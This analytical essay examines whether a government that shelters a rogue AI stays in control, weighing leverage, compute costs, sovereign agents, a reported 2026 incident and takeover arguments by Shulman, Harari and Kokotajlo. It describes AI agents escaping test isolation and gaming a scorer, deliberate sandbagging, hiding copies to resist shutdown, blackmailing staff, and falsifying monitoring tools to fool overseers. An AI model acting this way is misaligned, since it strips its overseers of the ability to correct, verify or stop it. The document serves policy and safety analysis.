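# Who controls whom when a state shelters a rogue AI system

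## What each side holds when a state shelters an AI

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and lawful operators. A state shelters one when its government, the host, gives the system computers, electricity and protection in return for strategic help, such as cyber operations, weapons research or intelligence analysis. The host can switch off the machines the AI runs on, but the AI can do work that the host's own people can't, so it isn't obvious which of them ends up controlling the other.

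No state is publicly known to have sheltered a rogue AI, and people who plan for rogue AI tend to treat governments as its targets. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, wrote in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that such a system could become "a novel class of threat actor". RAND, an American research institute, ran a crisis exercise four times in which participants advised the US president on a massive cyberattack, then learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. A host state instead chooses to take the system in.

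Generous and colleagues also unintentionally give a reason why a government might shelter a rogue AI. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, looking for a new way to break codes. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, for perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars. The figures are illustrative, and the comparison covers only problems whose answers are easy to check. Still, if strategic advantage comes to depend less on scarce experts and more on compute (the specialised chips and data centres on which an AI runs), a government with power stations but few experts has something to gain.

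### An imagined host

In this hypothetical case, a mid-sized autocracy is under international sanctions. Many of its best engineers have emigrated. Foreign firms won't sell it advanced chips, so it buys what it can through intermediaries. It has two state data centres, one outside the capital and one beside a hydroelectric dam. A capable model has escaped from a foreign developer, a copy has reached the data centre outside the capital, and the head of state decides to keep it. A few dozen officials and engineers, the operators, run the model and decide who may use it. Within a year, the model guards the government's networks, finds ways around the sanctions and drafts plans for the defence ministry. The developer's home government wants it destroyed. Nobody in the capital knows whether other copies are running elsewhere.

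The data centre received a set of weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model, but the file does nothing without compute. The host can be sure that it alone controls its own data centres, but it can never be quite sure that it alone controls the AI, because weights can be copied like any other file and chips can't.

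| Asset | Who holds it | What the holder can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and buildings | Host | Running time; fewer chips mean fewer simultaneous copies and slower work |
| Electricity | Host | All operation at a site, at once |
| Staff | Host | Repairs, spare parts, network connections, any errand in the physical world |
| Legal cover | Host | Refuge from foreign demands to seize or delete the weights |
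| Force | Host | Defence of the sites against sabotage or attack |
| Knowledge and skills | AI | Designs, code and analysis that nobody in the country could produce |
| Speed | AI | A response to a cyberattack within seconds |
| Access to networks | AI | Passwords, settings and the smooth running of systems it manages |
| Possible copies elsewhere | AI | Exclusive service; another copy could work for a rival |

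The host's assets are mostly physical, so it's obvious when the government withholds one. The AI's assets are services, which it can supply at less than full quality. If it does a weapons design badly on purpose, the result looks much like an honest attempt at a hard problem. How far the AI could get away with this depends on the task. When it is asked to break a code, the operators can see within the hour whether the messages are readable, but checking a five-year plan for the economy would take them at least five years.

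Leverage is the ability to change what another party does by threatening a loss or withholding a benefit. It depends heavily on each party's outside option, which is what that party can expect if the relationship ends. Let $V_H$ be the value of the arrangement to the host and $O_H$ the value of the host's outside option, with $V_A$ and $O_A$ defined the same way for the AI. If the arrangement ends, the host loses $V_H - O_H$ and the AI loses $V_A - O_A$. A party has more leverage when it would lose little and the other would lose a lot.

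Some invented numbers show how this can shift. When the AI arrives, the arrangement is worth 100 to each side, on its own scale. The host's outside option, managing without the AI, is worth 80. The AI's is worth 5, because it has nowhere else to run. If they broke the arrangement, the host would lose 20 and the AI 95. Three years later, the ministries have disbanded the teams whose work the AI took over, and the host's outside option has dropped to 30. The AI now has a copy on rented servers abroad, which raises its own to 60. A break would now lose the host 70 and the AI 40. The two scales aren't comparable unit for unit, so only the direction of change is meaningful. The host's position is much worse, even though the chips, the guards and the power switch are all where they were on the first day.

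### Use, dependence, influence and capture

Four conditions that can arise between the state and the AI need separate names, because "control" is too broad a word for them. The finance ministry in the imagined state can illustrate all four.

In *use*, the ministry asks the AI to look for flaws in the banks' software, and the ministry's own testers check the findings. The ministry could stop using the AI tomorrow and lose little. *Dependence* begins when the ministry has let those testers go. The minister still makes every decision, but stopping would now leave the banks exposed for a year or more.

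*Influence* is the AI's effect on the government's decisions themselves. The AI writes the weekly summary on the banks, and which bank the minister rescues depends partly on what the summary leaves out. He can overrule the AI, and sometimes does. *Capture* means that the AI settles the host's important decisions and the government can no longer reverse this. The minister signs what reaches his desk. If the cabinet votes to end the arrangement, it can't carry out the vote, because the payment system would stop or the order never reaches the people who would have to act on it.

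These conditions don't have to arise in that order. A country can depend completely on a dam that has no influence on anyone's decisions, and a ruler can follow an astrologer's every word and still be able to dismiss him. Capture also requires that the government lose the power to reverse its decisions. This is hard to recognise, because a government that agrees with good advice and one that can't refuse it leave the same record of decisions until somebody tries to undo one. In a related failure, the operators steer the government through the AI, and the head of state loses control to his own officials.

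### How near the premise is

The closest public event so far took place in July 2026 at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. The company was testing how well several models could break into software. The models ran as agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board that OpenAI had never approved. About 700 of them joined the attack.

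The agents' weights never left OpenAI's hardware, and the agents didn't copy them or look for other compute. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that someone could have unplugged the machines as a last resort. He describes the agents as rogue but "not truly sovereign".

OpenAI therefore held every asset in the host's part of the table, and its experience gives some evidence of how useful those assets are. The company's technical report gives the dates. An internal team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 20 July OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, which Hugging Face had made public four days earlier. By 23 July the company had reported that the whole family of models was shut down and their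 weights locked away, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. OpenAI (2026) also announced that it had encrypted the main model and barred its researchers from using it.

OpenAI's staff took nearly eight weeks after the first sighting to understand what they were looking at, and then about three days to complete the shutdown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. In the meantime, some agents had gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Evidently, the owner of a data centre may not know what runs in it, and this would be at least as true of the autocracy, which has fewer engineers. Their motives differ, however. OpenAI wanted the agents stopped and gave up little by stopping them, whereas a host that cuts the power also switches off its own network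 defences, and the system may have reason to resist.

The July agents showed no such resistance on their own behalf. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automated scorer worked. Some agents ran experiments that crashed their own runs, because the results would help the others cheat.

Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used this difference in a 2026 report to distinguish "persistent" agents from "sovereign" ones. According to the Romanian news outlet Digi24, he calls the agents of that summer persistent because they slipped out of control in the course of a task. A sovereign agent would pursue its own survival indefinitely, obtain compute, replicate across networks and resist shutdown. Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, a Serbian account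 of the same report, lists three ways Hayum says an agent could become sovereign: somebody might tell it to survive, somebody might give it a task so long or so hopeless that it never ends, or it might conclude that staying in existence is the best way to do its job.

Hayum's remedies include tighter security at points that an agent without a patron would have to pass, such as identity checks and payment systems. A state host can remove these obstacles because it issues identity papers and licenses banks.

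The more exact definition comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. A self-sovereign agent, as they define it, has four properties:

- it works without real-time human oversight;
- it acquires and spends enough resources to keep itself running "without a fixed human sponsor";
- it can move or copy itself between infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down;
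- it can change its strategies and tools as conditions change.

One framework divides an agent's path to independence into four levels. At level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts and compute and can shut the agent down by stopping the process. At level 2, the agent covers its own running costs, but its host can still disable it, however much money it has. At level 3, new copies appear faster than others can remove them ($\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$). At level 4, the agent also adapts to countermeasures.

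A sheltered AI doesn't meet this definition, because the host is its fixed sponsor. The model in the imagined autocracy has no copies abroad, so it is at level 1, however capable it is. Shelter is a substitute for sovereignty in that the AI accepts dependence on one state in exchange for compute and protection it couldn't secure alone. If it reached level 3 while still sheltered, it would keep those benefits and lose most of the vulnerability that comes with them.

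Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet. They cited a 2025 test of freelance jobs in which a leading agent finished only 2.5% of the work, though such results go out of date quickly. Partial versions do exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and produce successor agents. The paper uses "sovereign" in a different sense from Qu and colleagues, to describe an agent that runs in sealed areas inside a processor and can generate its own keys there. Nobody, including the person who deployed the agent, can extract those keys or inspect its state. If an AI ran this way in a state data centre, the host could cut the power but could not see what the AI was doing inside the sealed area.

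Ball suspects that today's leading systems may already have the capabilities on Qu and colleagues' list, and he predicts that sovereign agents are inevitable. The July incident showed that agents can break out of a confined test. Nobody has publicly reported a leading model exfiltrating its own weights outside a test, let alone finding a government willing to run them.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

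Some researchers object that "rogue" misdescribes what happened. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who have long doubted that AI must escape human control, grant that companies applied basic safeguards less well than they had expected. But according to the Indian Express, they also argue that the agents were still working on tasks OpenAI had given them, that humans could intervene, and that there was little sign the agents had lasting goals of their own. Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that words like "rogue" and "scheming" imply intentions that the behaviour doesn't establish. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University, worries about blame because companies, she says, describe a system as autonomous when the harm is spectacular and as a mere tool when it is mundane. Ministers in a state that shelters an AI could choose between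 the same two descriptions.

The objection is largely right about July. OpenAI described the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. But "rogue" in this report refers only to whose control a system is outside, and an AI can have leverage without wanting to be free. If the operators tell the model to keep the government's networks running and set no limit on the means, an order to shut down conflicts with the task. A model that pursues the task as persistently as the July agents pursued their scores might hide a spare copy or find a way around the order. Ball argues more generally that an agent with a distant objective may protect its compute, money and copies because losing them would hinder the objective, and that this requires no consciousness. The AI's motives also hardly matter to the host's dependence, since a finance ministry that has dismissed its software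 testers needs the AI whether or not it has any motives.

How well a threat works depends partly on the AI's goals. Cutting the power stops a program whatever its goals, but threatening to do so changes the program's behaviour only if it acts to avoid losing power. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* quotes one of the July agents as it weighed an experiment that could end its own run: "Sacrifice rational." Threatening to end that run would have had little effect on the agent. Generous and colleagues feared that a rogue AI "might be impossible to deter or threaten". A host could still shut down a system like that, but couldn't use the threat of shutdown to bargain with it.

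## The case that the host government stays in control

The model that reached the imagined autocracy can't run unless somebody gives it chips and electricity. Most of the case that the host stays in control follows from that. The supporting arguments come from work on other subjects, such as agents with no owner or superpowers that sabotage each other's data centres, so each one needs testing against a state that shelters an AI on purpose.

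### The cost of running a copy

Most software costs almost nothing to run once it exists. Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that large language models are a rare exception, because they need a lot of computation and somebody has to pay for the energy it uses. He calls this the only limit on replication that is intrinsic to AI; people will have to devise most of the others.

Let $c$ be the daily cost of running one copy of the AI and $r$ what that copy can earn in a day. Without a sponsor, a copy can save up for a second one only if $r > c$. Ball expects many agents to compete for small online jobs until the pay barely covers their running costs, so that $r$ falls towards $c$. Inside the host country, the government pays the running costs, and the number of copies is its budget divided by $c$.

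If a copy costs 40 dollars a day to run and can earn 30 (the numbers are invented), a fugitive copy loses 10 dollars a day. It could steal, as Ball thinks many agents will, and a theft of a million dollars would keep a hundred copies running for 250 days even if they earned nothing. But if the cost of running the same model halves, the daily loss becomes a profit of 10 dollars, unless competition has also reduced what a copy can earn. Running costs are therefore a strong barrier when the model arrives, but by the third year their strength depends on the price of compute.

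The hardware is also hard to hide in bulk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments can track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Few companies can make the chips, most of the world's AI compute is in large data centres, and satellites can easily spot an undeclared one. This applies to the hardware a whole government would rely on. A single copy of the AI system needs far less, and no satellite could pick it out on rented servers among thousands of ordinary customers.

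Chip scarcity can also weaken the host's control. The autocracy bought its chips through intermediaries, and Hendrycks and colleagues want future chips to check which country they are in and to stop working unless the supplier regularly renews their permission. If chipmakers adopted this, a foreign supplier could shut off any such chips the host acquired.

### A seller with one customer

The developer's home government wants the model destroyed, and any other state that took it in would risk sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state can expect its AI project to be disabled if any rival considers the risk unacceptable, and running a fugitive model gives rivals an unusually good reason to act. Few governments have the chips and spare electricity to run the model and are also willing to accept that danger. The host is therefore close to being the only state that would run the AI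 in exchange for its services.

A sole buyer only has to leave the seller slightly better off than the seller would be elsewhere, even if the service is worth more. In the numbers used earlier, the arrangement was worth 100 to the AI at the start, and its outside option was worth 5. The government could have cut the AI's running time until the arrangement was worth 6 to it, and the AI would still have done best to stay. By the third year, the AI had a copy abroad and an outside option of 60, so the government would have had to leave it with at least 61. This bargaining works only on an AI that acts to keep itself running.

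The host's position as sole buyer also depends on having the only copy of the AI. Unlike a scientist who defects, an AI with a second copy abroad can serve two governments at once. Ball also describes ways that AIs could do without a government altogether. Groups of agents could spread themselves over dozens of cloud companies, and he has met people, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release self-sustaining agents deliberately. He says he can't tell how large this economy will be. In one future he considers, operating independently isn't worthwhile and few agents do it. Otherwise, the host may lose its position as sole buyer within the first year or two.

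The host may also be able to replace the fugitive with another AI system. In an essay of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that governments can't stop the spread of AI as they slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, its core techniques are well known, and states can match the leading systems within months. Matching the leading systems within months seems optimistic for a country whose engineers have emigrated, but such a country could still download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and use that instead.

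Relying on replacement models is in some tension with the argument about scarce hardware. The host wants chips to be scarce, so that the AI has nowhere else to run, but it wants models to be plentiful, so that it can replace the AI. It could have both for a while, because a published model is free to copy but the chips to run it still cost money. The supply of replacement models should also improve with time, so the ability to replace the AI is one of the host's few advantages that can grow. The ministries would have to keep enough of their own staff to make the switch.

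### Rules inside the data centre

The government can also decide how the AI works. It can run the copies that guard its networks separately from the copies that draft defence plans, so that neither group sees the other's files. It can have a model from another developer review the code the AI writes, and route every outgoing connection through a gateway that the operators log. The operators are subject to the country's courts, and the government can dismiss them, search their homes or stop them from travelling, while the AI can do none of these things to anyone.

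The network has to block communication between copies, because telling them not to communicate isn't enough, as the July agents' message board showed. A second copy of the same model is also a poor inspector of the first, since whatever leads one to hide something would probably lead the other to overlook it.

Staff are more vulnerable to blackmail than they appear. Ball notes that AI agents can read a million words in seconds and could search existing data for affairs and other secrets. In the autocracy, the AI guards the government's networks, which carry the operators' messages. The job that makes it most useful to the government therefore also gives it the most material for blackmail. The government could keep the AI out of that job, but would lose its most useful work. Rules of this kind can last for decades, but only if people keep enforcing them after years without an incident.

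### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, the two computer scientists who objected to the word "rogue", describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the natural expectation that an AI far cleverer than the people who enforce its rules will win against them.

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their central step, which is to split "intelligence" into capability, or how well a system does a task, and power, or the ability to change one's surroundings. According to the summary in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they think power is what matters for judging risk. They argue that biology has never limited people, because most of what people can do comes from tools, and AI is now one of those tools. So the AI should be measured against a trained official who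 has AI of his own.

"AI as Normal Technology" therefore predicts that AI will far outperform trained people in relatively few tasks. In September 2025, the newsletter of the same name returned to two areas where it predicts no large lead: forecasting events such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that much of the error in forecasting is irreducible and that good teams with simple tools are already close to the limit. Persuasion matters more to the host, because a model that could talk its operators into anything wouldn't need a network connection. Experiments could overturn this prediction fairly easily, so a prudent government wouldn't stake its security on it.

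The two also argue that many limits on an AI's power are outside the system, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A model that becomes twice as good at finding software flaws still can't open a mechanical lock.

Patel (2026) gives a political version of the argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, he writes, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate, and that physicists don't run governments. In the autocracy, a colonel obeys the head of state partly because he expects the other colonels to obey, and he has no such reason to obey the AI.

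A reader commenting on Patel's essay objects that an AI, unlike a physicist, could run as thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals. That is a fair criticism of the comparison with a lone genius, but a thousand copies have no more authority over the colonel than one does. The more serious weakness in Patel's argument is that officials can lend the AI their authority. If the defence minister signs whatever the AI drafts, the colonel will carry out the AI's plans without knowing it. Patel explains well why the AI has no power when it arrives, but whether it gains power later depends on what the ministers delegate to it.

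Slow adoption would help the host, since ministries that take up AI gradually keep their own experts for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow adoption wherever mistakes are costly. One of their examples is a sepsis warning tool from the health software company Epic. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. But an autocrat under sanctions can order his ministries to hurry, and no independent regulator will stop him.

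Narayanan and Kapoor have become less confident. In 2025 they wrote that control without alignment (restraining an AI from outside, without first giving it the right goals) "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, they published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They still think known methods would have prevented the incident, but they now call the control of AI agents an unsolved problem. They expect control to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. They count it in their favour that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

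That is reasonable evidence about the first years of shelter. However, the argument now depends on investment that is unlikely in a sanctioned state with few engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss control by operators who don't intend harm. But the autocracy wants its AI to break into other countries' systems, so it can't forbid the AI to practise the skills that would help it escape.

### What an army can destroy

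As a last resort, the host government can destroy the data centre running the AI. Hendrycks and colleagues base much of their strategy on the premise that nobody can fully protect a data centre. No current defence would save one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Burying it would make construction take three to five times longer and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. They conclude that the great powers will deter one another from a bid for AI dominance, because each can sabotage the others' projects.

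That argument is about attacks by rival states. The host could destroy the AI's sites much more easily, since there are only two and its soldiers are already inside the fence. The AI also needs those soldiers to keep foreign saboteurs out. The ability to destroy the sites is the host's longest-lasting advantage, because a power transformer is just as easy to wreck after the AI has given three years of good service.

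Explosives don't reach a copy abroad, though, and foreign threats encourage the host to spread the AI over more sites, all of which it would later have to find and destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the off switch becomes too damaging to use once an economy depends on AI. A government can remain able to destroy its data centres long after it stops being willing to, so its threats to do so may not be credible.

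The host government also has to know when to act. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November 2026 that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure", and the company had needed weeks to understand what was happening.

### Whether a safe AI is still worth having

All these restrictions make the AI less useful to the government. A government that seals the AI in a building, cuts its connections and checks everything it produces may gain little in return for the risk of sheltering it.

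How much the autocracy loses depends on the work. An engineer quoted in The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine* (2026) distinguishes giving an agent information from giving it authority. A system that analyses a bank transaction needs only information, while one that approves the transfer needs authority. The autocracy's tasks include both kinds.

| Work | What the AI needs | What the host loses by sealing it off |
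|---|---|---|
| Codebreaking | Intercepted messages | Almost nothing |
| Weapons designs | Technical files | Little speed, but every design needs slow and expensive tests |
| Economic planning | Statistics | Little, though errors may take years to appear |
| Network defence | Authority to block traffic at once | Most of the value |
| Getting round sanctions | Accounts, money and contacts abroad | Nearly all of the value |

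In the earlier numbers, the arrangement was worth 100 to the host and managing without the AI was worth 80, so the AI added 20. Suppose 12 of those 20 come from work it can do in a sealed building, and checking that work takes away 4. A sealed AI then leaves the host with $80 + 12 - 4 = 88$, which is worse than 100 but better than having no AI. The objection succeeds only if checking takes away more than 12. It might for weapons designs that nobody in the country can judge. Code is another awkward case, because software the AI writes in the sealed building will later run outside it.

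The harder problem is that the government will be tempted to lift the restrictions. It would gain another 12 at once, and the loss of leverage would come years later. During the first serious cyberattack, the defence minister will ask for the AI to be allowed to block intruders without waiting for approval, and in that moment the minister may well be right. Hendrycks and colleagues describe loss of control as a series of such small, apparently sensible decisions. A host can keep most of the benefit and stay in control, but it has to accept being weaker in the meantime than a rival that takes more risks.

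The view that the host stays in control would be refuted if a host had sealed off the AI, kept its own experts and a replacement model, and posted guards at both sites, but still failed when it ordered the AI stopped or tried to reverse one of the AI's decisions. Observers would have to list these precautions in advance, or a defender of the view could always say afterwards that the host had been careless. The case would also be weakened if a capable model ran for a year on compute it paid for itself, with no state protecting it and several trying to remove it. Neither the cost of compute nor the shortage of protectors would then keep a sheltered AI with its host, and the host's soldiers could destroy only the copies within their reach.

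## The case that the AI ends up in control

People who expect the AI to end up in control mostly accept that the host state owns the chips and can cut the power. They think the host will lose these advantages without noticing, or will stop wanting to use them. Most of them wrote about AI takeover in general or about whole societies, so their arguments need some adapting to fit a case involving one government and one fugitive model.

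### A deal with a country that is behind

Carl Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, came closest to describing a host state in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He imagines an AI that has copied its weights out of its developer's computers and approaches governments that are behind in the technology, such as North Korea, Russia and China. The AI asks for server farms and for workers to build robots, and offers inventions that would let the country catch up. The leaders would have good reason to distrust the offer, so the AI hands over something they can check at once. It also tells them that another government may accept if they refuse.

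Patel, who argued three years later that intelligence isn't power, hoped that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it never voted for the officials who used to govern it, and that treating its partners well would require little sacrifice. It would bargain better than any human negotiator and, after breaking into enough networks, would know the other side's secrets. It might also threaten individual leaders with assassination. This could work even on sensible leaders, as long as they feared a rival with the AI's help more than they feared the AI itself.

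In Shulman's scenario, the AI controls the server farms it receives, whereas the imagined autocracy posted its own guards and kept the power switch. A government that gave an AI this control would lose most of its leverage on the first day. A careful host would refuse, and an AI with nowhere else to run would probably settle for less.

His other argument applies even to a careful host. The tools for watching an AI are computer programs. If the AI can hack the servers it runs on, or if engineers ask it to help write the next version of the monitoring software, it can change what those tools report. The owners can then lose control without knowing it, because the reports still look good. Shulman calls this a Potemkin village, after the fake villages a Russian minister supposedly built to please Catherine the Great. Patel adds the example of Ken Thompson, who co-developed the Unix operating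 system and showed that he could build a secret login for himself into it.

The autocracy is badly placed to prevent the AI from taking control. Its best engineers have left, and the AI is probably the best programmer in the country. When the gateway that logs outgoing connections breaks down, the operators will be tempted to let the AI repair it.

Shulman concedes that people could still destroy the servers, at least until the AI controls the society around it or has infrastructure that runs without humans. In the version of his scenario where the AI waits, humans build the robot factories and the automated army, and discover that they have lost control when the army ignores an order. A mid-sized state under sanctions can't build such an army soon. Shulman also suggests that an AI with a pandemic weapon could deter a government from touching its servers, but in the autocracy the AI would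 need a laboratory and people willing to work there to make the weapon.

### One man to persuade

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari warns dictators not to rush to embrace AI. He says generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, while no emperor fell to a democratic revolution. Whoever controls the one person at the top controls the empire, he argues, and an autocrat who takes in an AI gains a subordinate he has no chance of controlling.

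In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that an AI that learned to manipulate the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In an autocracy, it needs to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide to Harari's book of that name, adds that a regime can't control a bot through fear or punishment, the way it controls people.

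The argument from centralisation applies well to the imagined state. The head of state learns about the army, the economy and his own ministers through a few offices, and once the AI writes the briefings for all of those offices, nobody is left to contradict it. His suspicion gives him only limited protection, because a ruler who distrusts his generals welcomes an adviser with no family ties to the army.

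Harari goes too far when he compares manipulating an autocrat to stealing candy from a baby. The courtiers who managed it had often known the ruler for years, and it could still end badly for them. Tiberius had Sejanus, the guard commander Harari cites, put to death. Centralisation also works in the host's favour. The AI has only one man to persuade, but it would have to keep him persuaded for years, because he can end the arrangement at any time without asking a parliament or a court.

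Harari himself thinks a single computer is extremely unlikely to take over the world. He is more afraid of a surveillance state that millions of AIs run for a human dictator, where the host would still be in charge.

### A state that no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their governments without any AI plotting against them. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, run the administration and fight. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order or join a coup.

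AI could take over this work, and each replacement would make sense by itself because AI saves money, rival states are doing the same, and an AI clerk doesn't take bribes. Once people expect machines to take a job, fewer of them train for it, so the next replacement becomes harder to avoid.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and give everyone else less attention. The comparison supports the claim about citizens but is little evidence that rulers lose control, since oil revenue makes a ruler less dependent on taxpayers but can't direct his decisions. Kulveit and colleagues also list greater control among the reasons why governments will adopt AI. AI officials, if the state controls them, don't build their own followings or defy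 the government out of conviction. An autocrat would see this as a gain in power, and it might be one for a few years.

A rogue AI has already escaped somebody's control. An officer who might refuse to fire on a crowd is also someone who would cut the power to the data centre. When the head of state replaces him with software, he removes a possible traitor but also someone who could act against the AI. Unlike an oil field, the sheltered AI might exploit the officer's absence.

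*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a halfway stage. Politicians still make the formal decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Checking the answers may require another AI. The autocracy's dependence on the AI would give the AI influence in this way, and it could happen whatever the AI's motives. This is also the slowest route to capture, and a government that noticed in time could hire people again if the country still had any with the skills.

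### Cortés and his allies

Shulman expects human factions to carry out much of an AI takeover, each for its own reasons. His historical example comes from an earlier essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), in which Daniel Kokotajlo asked how a few hundred Europeans could take over empires of millions.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, who resented Aztec rule and saw a chance to end it. Afterwards the Spanish broke their treaties with these allies and claimed the whole region. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the Inca emperor hostage and gave orders through him.

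Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can win with only moderately better technology. He thinks the Spanish conquistadors also had more cunning, or at least more practice, in dealing with strangers, while the people they met had never faced anything like them. He imagines a war in which only one side has AI advisers. That side wins, but by the end the advisers have become its real rulers. His later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle.

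Readers objected that disease accounted for much of the Spanish success. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first restricted his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the restriction after reading three long history books. His third case supports the broader claim. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, seized ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513 without help from plague or civil war, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did. But Afonso only wanted ports, and both conquests of whole empires in Kokotajlo's sample took place during epidemics. A sanctioned country whose engineers have emigrated is in some disorder, but far less than Peru was in 1532.

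The sample also leaves out failed expeditions. When a listener asked about them, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of hunger or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly died the same way.

Another objection is that the Spanish controlled less than maps show. A commenter on the talk pointed out that the Spanish didn't speak the local languages at first, left most local rulers in place and collected tribute through the existing system. More direct control took a very long time to establish. This makes the analogy less dramatic, but not necessarily more comforting for a host, because an AI could govern in much the same way through ministers who keep their titles and offices.

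The autocracy's position is closest to that of Tlaxcala, the city that took Cortés in after he had fled the Aztec capital with heavy losses. He had useful weapons, and Tlaxcala was already thinking of rebelling against the Aztec empire, so it used him to fight it. Tlaxcala won, and the Spanish then treated its people better than they treated its neighbours. But the city had lost its independence through a series of steps that had each probably looked sensible.

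The comparison with Cortés fails on supplies and reinforcements. He had armed men of his own, and he enlarged his army by defeating and absorbing a Spanish force sent to arrest him. The sheltered AI's only reinforcements are more copies of itself, which run on the host's chips. If it also has copies running on chips abroad, the host's position is closer to Tlaxcala's.

### What the tests of 2026 measured

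Shulman's scenario requires an AI that is very good at breaking into computers and at dealing with people. Researchers measured both skills in 2026.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker's aim is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database, which involves finding weaknesses, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take human experts about 20 hours.

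AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, from the American developer Anthropic, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

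These simulations are easier than a real attack. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. It also starts with access to the network. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

These differences are large for an outside attacker but smaller for a sheltered AI that guards the government's networks, because it is already inside and is part of the defence. Its main difficulty is staying unnoticed. Suppose it must take over five separate networks and has a 0.6 chance of success at each, the newer model's success rate. Its chance of getting all five is $0.6^5 \approx 0.08$. If nobody notices a first failure and it can try each network twice, the chance rises to $(1 - 0.4^2)^5 \approx 0.42$. AISI didn't measure detection, and real attempts wouldn't be independent, so the numbers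 only illustrate how much the AI's chances depend on whether the operators are watching.

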